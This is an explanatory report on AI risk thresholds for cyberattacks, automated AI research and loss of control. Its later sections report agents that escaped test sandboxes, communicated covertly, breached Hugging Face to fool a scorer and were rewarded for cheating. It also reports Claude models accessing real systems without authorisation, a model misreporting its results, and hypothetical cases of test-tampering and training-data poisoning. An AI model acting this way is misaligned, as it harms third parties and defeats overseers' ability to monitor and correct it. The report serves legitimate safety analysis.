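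The models' methods may matter more than their scores. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen this behaviour in its cyber ranges before. Defenders can prepare for known techniques, but that preparation helps less against an attacker that invents new ones during the attack.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists three other advantages. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team or AI defender was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off one family of Windows protections that didn't work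 in the simulation. The software also had no updates from September onwards.

AISI also set up the range incorrectly. The models were supposed to break in from outside, but a network error let them reach internal services from the start, though without login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI will test the two starting points separately in future.

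The head start is fairly realistic, because real attackers often begin with some access after buying a stolen password or tricking an employee. The result is therefore good evidence of what can happen once an attacker is inside, but offers little evidence about breaking in from outside. The outdated software is also fairly realistic, since many companies are two months behind on updates.

The absence of defenders is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to real companies. A typical run lasted 15 hours, long enough for a competent security team to notice the attack and disconnect the affected machines. The models had no reason to avoid detection, so nobody knows how they would have done if being detected could have ended the attack. On the other hand, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled human partner could have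 improved them.

The low cost matters even with these caveats. At the median price, an attacker could use GPT-6.2 Astra against a thousand networks like Zero Energy for $168,000, and could afford for most of those attacks to fail.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. They do seem to support it on the second condition, and the evidence for the rating was stronger in December than when OpenAI announced it in September. Zero Energy also comes close to Meta's description of a company-sized network protected by best practice, although on a strict reading its missing updates and lack of a security team could rule it out.

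### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the clearest case of AI running much of a real attack. A group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but China denied this.

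People chose the targets and stepped in perhaps four to six times in each campaign to approve the main decisions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in between. It surveyed networks, found weaknesses, gathered login details and sorted through stolen data, much faster than human hackers could have.

The group got into only a small number of its targets and stole information, and Anthropic reported no destruction. Claude claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published enough technical evidence to verify its account. The percentage is also Anthropic's own estimate of effort, and the few decisions left to people may have mattered most.

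AI-assisted attacks have since become more common. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC observed this increase from September 2026 and heard of incidents from organisations in several sectors. The attackers used software designed for authorised security testing, in which AI agents carry out the steps of an intrusion. One such package, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission.

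These attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers mostly relied on cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, so the rise did not require anything like Astra at full strength and is not evidence that criminals were using it.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts were not yet seeing a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true, because attackers can switch to AI tools without attacking more often, or attack more often through old flaws rather than new ones. The total number of attacks and the damage they do would be more useful measures, but the NCSC gave neither in its November warning.

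### The November outages

For a few days in November 2026, a cluster of failures looked like the sort of event capability thresholds are meant to prevent. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages or that the outages were linked. Microsoft also said AI didn't cause its outage. The outages therefore shouldn't count as evidence that catastrophic AI attacks have begun.

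Large computer systems often fail without being attacked. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Anyone judging by the damage alone would have suspected a hostile state. Investigators need more specific evidence to identify an attack, such as malicious software, signs of unauthorised access or the same point of entry in several victims.

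AI may still have contributed indirectly. Organisations are rushing to fix flaws that AI has found, and a hurried fix can break a working system. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on this kind of repair work. Such outages are a harm linked to AI's new ability to find flaws, but they are very different from an attack.

Investigators who confirm that an attack took place may still be unable to tell what AI contributed. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers were using its computers, which recorded their requests. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company has those records. The victim sees only the intrusion, which may look much like the work of a fast, well-staffed human team. Public counts of AI-run attacks could therefore miss many of the most serious ones.

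### Reasons to doubt that a catastrophe is close

Defenders have the same tools and some advantages. They can search their own source code, test their own networks without hiding, and fix a flaw permanently once they find it. AISI tried this in a two-week exercise on a test version of its research platform. It reports that the models helped its staff find several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

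On a larger scale, Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in May 2026 alone, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. By November, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, as Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported. (The Linux figure sounds worse than it is, because its maintainers give almost any bug that might affect security its own entry.)

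Tests can also overstate what a model would do in practice. In a study by the consultancy Booz Allen, described by The Next Web, nearly every model found a flaw that the researchers had planted, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large piece of software. Booz Allen concluded that defenders have some time to prepare. The evidence is shaky, because the same study reports that Anthropic's models spotted the genuine flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. Astra's zero-days are harder to dismiss because they were not planted.

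Breaking into a computer is also only part of causing physical damage. An attacker trying to wreck a power station has to understand that particular plant, which will have mechanical protections and manual controls that work when the computers don't. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers, but workers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controls of a Saudi petrochemical plant but only triggered a shutdown, apparently by mistake. Solving Cooling Tower shows that a model can get further into this kind of system than before, but a range can't reproduce every peculiarity of a real plant.

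Nobody has publicly documented a mass-casualty cyberattack, with or without AI, but individual deaths do occur. In 2025, a London hospital trust said that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider the year before had contributed to a patient's death. Killing thousands would probably require many hospitals or utilities to fail together for a long time. The people best able to cause that have mostly worked for governments, which fear retaliation, while criminal gangs generally want their victims to survive and pay.

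### Patching delays and the spread of capability

The argument from defence is weakest on timing, because many users are slow to install fixes. In March 2017, Microsoft released an update for the flaw that made both WannaCry and NotPetya so destructive. The WannaCry ransomware struck two months later and disrupted hospitals across England. NotPetya followed six weeks after that. Many victims of both attacks still hadn't installed the update.

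An update can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Turning a known flaw into a working exploit used to take scarce skill, which gave users some time to install the update. ExploitBench measures this skill. As models get better at it, the time between an update's release and the first attacks shrinks.

A simple calculation shows why faster discovery can leave people worse off for a while. The average number of flaws that are public but not yet fixed on a given system equals the number disclosed per month multiplied by the months it takes to install each fix. Suppose a company's software has 20 disclosed flaws a month and the company takes two months to update. It has 40 open flaws at any time. If AI raises disclosures to 200 a month and the company works at the same speed, it has 400. To get back to 40, it would have to install updates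 within about six days. (The numbers are invented, and most flaws are useless to an attacker. A company that installs updates in batches can also close many at once.)

Some organisations can't work that fast. Industrial control systems often run for months without a break, and a failed update could stop production or endanger workers. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) argues that owners who can't update their equipment within three days should concentrate on disconnecting it from the internet. This is good advice, since a model can't exploit a machine it can't reach, but it does little against an intruder already inside the company's network.

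An AI agent's mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to the next target, but a defender whose agent shuts down the wrong server has caused an outage in its own organisation. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon started from a security researcher's maxim that an attacker's problems are technical while a defender's are political. For example, a hospital may know which system it needs to replace but have no budget for it.

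The balance could still favour defence in the long run, because developers can use models to remove flaws before they release a program, and each program has a limited number of flaws. The danger is greatest until then, and in old systems that nobody will repair. The NCSC expects a lasting divide between systems that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and a large number that don't. Its head, Richard Horne, expects attackers to use AI at scale against known flaws in old technology by 2028. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

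By then, many more people will probably have tools as good as today's best. GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at 40% of its predecessor's cost. Open-weight models lagged by six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests but have since narrowed the gap. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that non-experts benefit too. In its tests, one model also continued a different model's work in an already compromised system, which saved time and money. If a victim cleans up only part of an intrusion, the next one may therefore be easier.

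Damage large enough to meet California's threshold now looks like a realistic near-term result of AI-assisted attacks. Human criminals already caused that much at Change Healthcare with a stolen password, and AI lets more criminals attempt such attacks. OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm, at least twenty times the cost of NotPetya, is much further off. To reach it, attackers would need either to hit a system on which most of an economy depends or to succeed against a great many companies before defenders could respond. Cheap, automated attacks make the second route more plausible than it was a year ago, but no disclosed AI-run attack has come close to OpenAI's threshold.

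## AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google list the ability to help build better AI models alongside weapons in their frameworks. Although this ability does no harm in itself, they include it mainly because faster research could bring the other dangers sooner.

Suppose a company expects its models to reach a dangerous biological capability in 18 months and needs 12 months to build the safeguards. The safeguards will be ready six months early. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the capability will arrive in nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready. AI could speed up work on the safeguards too, but some of that work is hard to speed up. The laboratory trial of novices, for example, was already out of date when its results appeared, and would have been twice as far behind if progress had been twice as fast.

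The other worry is that people will understand new models less well. If AI agents write the training code, choose the experiments and summarise the results, staff may approve a model without knowing why it improved. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's research. Misaligned models could also sabotage the research.

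Companies are deliberately trying to build AI that speeds up AI research, unlike AI that can help make weapons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision. OpenAI argues that such a system could also do safety research and help build defences, but says these benefits don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

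### Helping researchers, replacing them, and the loop

AI helps researchers when it does part of the work and people make the main decisions, and it replaces them when a company could maintain the same pace of research without them. In a loop often called recursive self-improvement, better models speed up the research that produces still better models.

AI can create a feedback loop in AI research without replacing researchers, because an assistant that makes them faster also speeds up work on its own successor. According to METR (2026), Anthropic overlooked this in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

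A loop can also slow down, because the easiest improvements come first. Suppose each new generation of models doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to develop. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next ones take 9 months, then about 7, then 5. If each needs three times as much work, they take 18 months and then 27. AI is helping to build its successor in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones well.)

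### The thresholds

| Company | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, older test | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Anthropic, older test | Progress in one year equals two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| Anthropic, since July 2026 | A model could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
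| Anthropic, since July 2026 | The pace of progress doubles, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase |
| OpenAI, High | The model is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
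| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

Anthropic's entry-level test was easy to picture but hard to apply, because a model might do most of the listed duties without learning on the job, asking colleagues for help or noticing odd results as a junior researcher would. The test also covered only one job, while the danger depends on how fast the whole company's research advances.

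Anthropic's older measure of pace used "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It estimated average growth from 2018 to 2024 at about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one year meant roughly 1,000-fold growth. In principle, a company could have achieved that growth by buying an enormous number of chips, with no help from AI.

The July 2026 version excludes that case because it takes the cause of the doubling into account. It also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much, and it requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects the doubling, which makes sense for an early warning because benchmark scores come out after the research that produced them.

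OpenAI's Critical level is much higher than Anthropic's measure of pace, because it requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. Reaching it would trigger the same halt in development as the Critical level for biology. Google's acceleration level has no set multiple, so the company decides what "substantially" means. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both Google levels as not reached.

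All the measures of pace depend on the company as much as on the model. The same model could double the pace of progress at a laboratory with plenty of chips and good ideas, but add very little at another.

### Why faster coding doesn't speed up everything

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. A researcher spends four weeks writing code, four waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips, and two deciding what to try and making sense of the results.

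| What AI speeds up | Coding | Experiments | Judgement | Total | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 1.0× |
| Coding, twofold | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 1.25× |
| Coding, to no time at all | 0 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 1.7× |
| Coding and judgement, tenfold | 0.4 weeks | 4 weeks | 0.2 weeks | 4.6 weeks | 2.2× |

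Doubling the speed of coding makes the project only 25% faster, and even instant coding wouldn't double its speed. A researcher can start a second project while the first one's experiments run, but if the company's chips are already in constant use, more code mostly lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run.

Researchers can still get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Economists often model this kind of trade-off with a formula in which output depends on both labour and equipment. If labour and computing power matter equally, research progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, doubling the labour then raises progress by about 41%, and doubling progress takes four times the labour.

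Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding is half of a researcher's job, and the same formula is used to combine coding with the other half, that is equivalent to having 2.8 times the labour. With the same number of chips, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because AI tends to write longer programs than people do, and people ask it for code they would not have bothered to write themselves.

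Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubled pace of progress to the labour needed for it. Part of the improvement in models comes from using more chips to train them. If that part hasn't accelerated, better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Under the square-root formula, this takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with this estimate, although people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

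### How much research AI can do unaided

In 2025, METR researchers defined a model's "50% time horizon" as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. To measure it, they timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, the best horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

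Success half the time isn't enough for most real work, and METR's main tasks have answers that a program can check. OpenAI's figures come from jobs its own researchers gave to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

METR finds about 50% success on 27-hour tasks, and OpenAI finds slightly less on tasks of around three hours. The two groups measured different things, so the ninefold gap is rough. Still, it suggests that a model's horizon on tidy tasks greatly overstates how long it can work alone inside a company, where instructions are incomplete and the code has many undocumented quirks. OpenAI's success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If they delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the rate will understate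 progress.

AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or nearly $600,000 over a working year. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day. The extra labour also uses chips, a company's scarcest resource, which could otherwise run experiments.

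OpenAI concluded in September that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system is useful well before it is reliable, because a person can discard its failed attempts.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace of research comes from METR's staff, who spent several months examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's contribution probably explains most of the increase and saw no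 bottleneck that would clearly stop the pace from rising further.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, because publishing it could help competitors. The main public measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. Tests are well suited to the kinds of work at which models have improved fastest. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, found that acceleration in three public measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress in abilities that are harder to test may not have doubled.

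On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The August Risk Report covered models up to July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

METR's complaint was partly about wording. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, which put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Anthropic could reply that it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and most of the relevant researchers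 at both organisations lean towards thinking that it had not crossed the twofold threshold by July.

The plausible range, 1.3 to 3, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The public wording was defensible, but it made a borderline case sound settled. METR suggested "roughly two", which would have been more informative.

METR's two conclusions are compatible because the threshold is an early warning about pace, and the July models still needed people to direct them. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

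### Anthropic's November determination

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, rated the risk from automated research as low and said the model was well below the level of the company's human researchers. Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold.

Anthropic made the announcement in the documents for its sale of shares to the public. On October 26, according to Zinner, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace and the models it expected to build, not by what it had seen current models do.

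One day before that last filing, Anthropic published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card is about one existing model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

METR (2026) gives some support to Anthropic's judgement that the current model has not crossed the threshold. It found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, largely because of strong results in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but thought the model unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. That is stronger evidence against AI replacing researchers than against it speeding up their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that METR's estimate of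 a doubled pace should have led Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed for this model too. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also thinks the company has crossed it.

Anthropic was right to count expected progress, because a warning that comes after the event is much less useful. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the company hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. It is also unusual to publish such a finding in a prospectus. Anthropic was about to raise around $60 billion, and securities law penalises companies that leave important risks out of a prospectus, so it had a strong reason to disclose the finding there. Zinner could not find a separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

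### Work that nobody can check automatically

Models do much better on tasks where a computer can check the answer than on other tasks, which is the main reason to doubt that they will soon replace researchers. Both METR and Epoch AI have found this gap in their tests.

The way developers train models helps explain the gap. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and a program can easily check whether code runs. It is much harder to grade a choice of research direction that might take two years to show results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly when METR asked them to do some work of this kind. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised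 that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but thinks that understanding their abilities more fully will take much more work.

Epoch AI ran a broader trial using its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of test scores. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

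An average of 65% doesn't mean that AI has automated 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an October round of the trial. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who didn't check the setup.

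The trial is less reassuring about the future. The best models in October scored 65%, so the top score rose 17 points within weeks, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch's work also differs from building frontier models. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, offers a more direct test of that work, called InnovationEval, and early results indicate that AI can't yet automate it.

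How much AI can speed up AI research depends heavily on how much of that research a computer can check. Much of it seems checkable. For example, a researcher can change the training method, train a small model and see whether its errors fall. An AI system with little research judgement could make progress on such problems by trying thousands of variations, if it had enough chips. Other questions, such as which results from small models will hold in very large ones, are expensive to test and depend more on judgement. This is probably why AI can contribute a great deal to faster research at Anthropic while falling well short of replacing its researchers.

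Cotra calculates that if the acceleration continued on trend, it would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year. That is possible, but it assumes that neither judgement nor computing power will hold progress back, and there is little public evidence on either. Present evidence better supports a pace that stays at about double for a year or two, which would still halve the time available for building safeguards.

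OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help with safety, but AI's weakness in open-ended work may limit how much they can. A program can measure gains in coding ability much more easily than gains in trustworthiness. If AI speeds up easily checked research the most, capabilities may improve faster than the means of controlling them. METR's experiment is a small example, because models failed to design evaluations well, and capability thresholds depend on that kind of work.

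## Loss of control

Faster AI research leaves less time to learn how to control the systems it produces. Loss of control occurs only when AI systems act against the will of the people responsible for them and those people cannot readily stop or correct them. This excludes a hard-to-stop system that does what its owners want and a disobedient agent that its operator notices and switches off.

In misuse, a person intends the harm. A model makes an error when it tries to do what people asked and fails. Ordinary misbehaviour is misalignment that people can notice and correct, such as a chatbot flattering its users when its developer wanted candour. The difference between error and misalignment matters because making a model more capable fixes many errors but makes a misaligned model more dangerous.

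Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives a fairly exact test for misalignment, which Mowshowitz quotes and mostly praises in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A computation inside the model is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. This includes computations that nobody can observe but excludes honest mistakes.

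Mistakes can still lead to loss of control. Mowshowitz, citing the researcher Nate Soares, writes that a careless AI that is not itself misaligned could create a misaligned system by starting many other agents or training a new model badly.

### Tendency, capability and opportunity

A misaligned model can cause a loss of control only if three conditions hold together. First, it must tend to act against its developers' wishes. A habit of finishing tasks by any available means could be enough, even without a desire for power. Second, it must be capable of doing serious harm that way, which usually includes being able to hide what it is doing. Third, it must have access to something important when nobody would notice and step in.

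In one hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to free up storage space. The agent misreads a folder name, deletes the customer records and reports what it has done. In a second, a developer asks a model to write a program that passes a set of tests. The model can't do it, so it changes the tests, and a reviewer notices the next day. In a third, a model that helps prepare training data for the next version secretly adds examples that will give its successor a preference the developers don't want.

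| Condition | Deletes data by mistake | Cheats on a test | Secretly shapes its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to act against developers' wishes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability to do serious harm that way | Yes | No, it can't hide the change | Yes |
| Opportunity that oversight leaves open | Yes, until someone restores the backup | No, a reviewer checks the work | Yes, if nobody checks the data |
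| Result | Error | Ordinary misbehaviour | Loss of control |

The agent in the first case may do the most damage in a single day, but the company can correct it and the agent doesn't resist. The third model does no visible damage. Its developers could train several generations of models without knowing that they no longer have the intended aims, and each generation could help pass the unintended aims to the next.

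Removing any one condition would prevent the third outcome. A model without the tendency would leave the data alone. A less capable model would make changes clumsy enough for staff to notice. An independent check of the data could catch even a capable and badly misaligned model.

The second case could be much more serious if the tests decided whether a new model was safe to release. The same cheating could then put a dangerous model into use.

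### How three companies define the risk

Anthropic is concerned with a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Its August report lists eight pathways. A model could undermine safety research by holding back effort in general or sabotaging particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning their training data, as in the third invented case. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

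METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was also about AI agents running inside a company without authorisation. It was a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

Google DeepMind's misalignment levels concern a model's ability to escape oversight. In the February 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the first level if it understood its situation well enough and could act stealthily enough that, without extra safeguards, Google couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reached the second level if Google couldn't rule this out even while monitoring the model's output, including its written reasoning.

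Meta starts from the outcome, a loss of control that people can't feasibly reverse, and looks for ways a control mechanism could fail.

Anthropic's category depends heavily on a model's access, Google's levels on its ability, and Meta's on how bad the result would be. None of the three companies bases a threshold on how often a model tries to get around its developers.

### Why ability is a poor guide to this risk

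A company assessing misuse can assume that some of a model's millions of users will want to cause harm, so the main question is what the model can help them do. The risk of loss of control also depends on the model's own tendency to cause harm, which training can strengthen or weaken. Two equally capable models could therefore pose very different risks, and a new model could be safer than the less capable one it replaces.

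A capability threshold is still useful as an early warning. If a model can't carry out serious sabotage or hide it, its developer can rely on that inability without knowing what the model would do if it were more capable. Once the model is capable enough to do both, the developer needs evidence that it won't misbehave or that oversight would catch the misbehavior in time.

Evidence about a model's tendencies is harder to collect than evidence about its abilities. Testers can push a model to do its best when they measure ability, but pushing would change the normal behaviour they want to see when they measure tendencies. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

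Tests can also miss rare misbehaviour. If a model completes n independent trials without misbehaving, the tester can be about 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below 3/n. After 54,000 clean trials, that limit is about one in 18,000. A model with that rate would misbehave more than 500 times in ten million tasks. A developer would need about three million clean trials to lower the limit to one in a million, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

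### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, all three conditions held for a few days at OpenAI. The company was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures whether agents can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments. According to OpenAI, they began accessing the internet on July 8, found login details that other people had left exposed, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and July 13. They downloaded four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data.

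Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

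The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. The second account is more worrying for control, because an agent that learns to fool the scorer weakens the means of checking every task, not just the one it cheated on.

The attack was probably unnecessary even for that purpose. Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They didn't use it because they believed the scorer would check how they got the answers, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

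Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent, while active, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the main message board. The group achieved things that its members couldn't have achieved alone, which is a problem for safety tests that examine one agent at a time.

OpenAI attributes the tendency partly to training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe systems the agents had no reason to access had both become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

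Oversight failed more than once before the break-in. In May, during training, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alert, on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised service offline. It restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and within about a day the agents had found a new way to communicate.

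The activity faded after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. OpenAI detected it only on July 19, six days after the break-in was over. The agents were therefore out of control for several days. They would have been easy to stop if the right people had known what they were doing, and there is no sign that they had plans beyond the test.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling the incident "possibly the first of its kind". A day earlier, OpenAI had described another recent escape, in which a different pre-release model got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

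### Claude models that attacked real systems

Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found smaller incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

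The company found three of these cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote). It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about how often such break-ins happen. It is weaker evidence about misbehaviour that doesn't involve the internet, because the first stage of the search selected transcripts for signs of internet access.

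A separate case is harder to attribute to a configuration error, because AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

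### When training rewards the wrong thing

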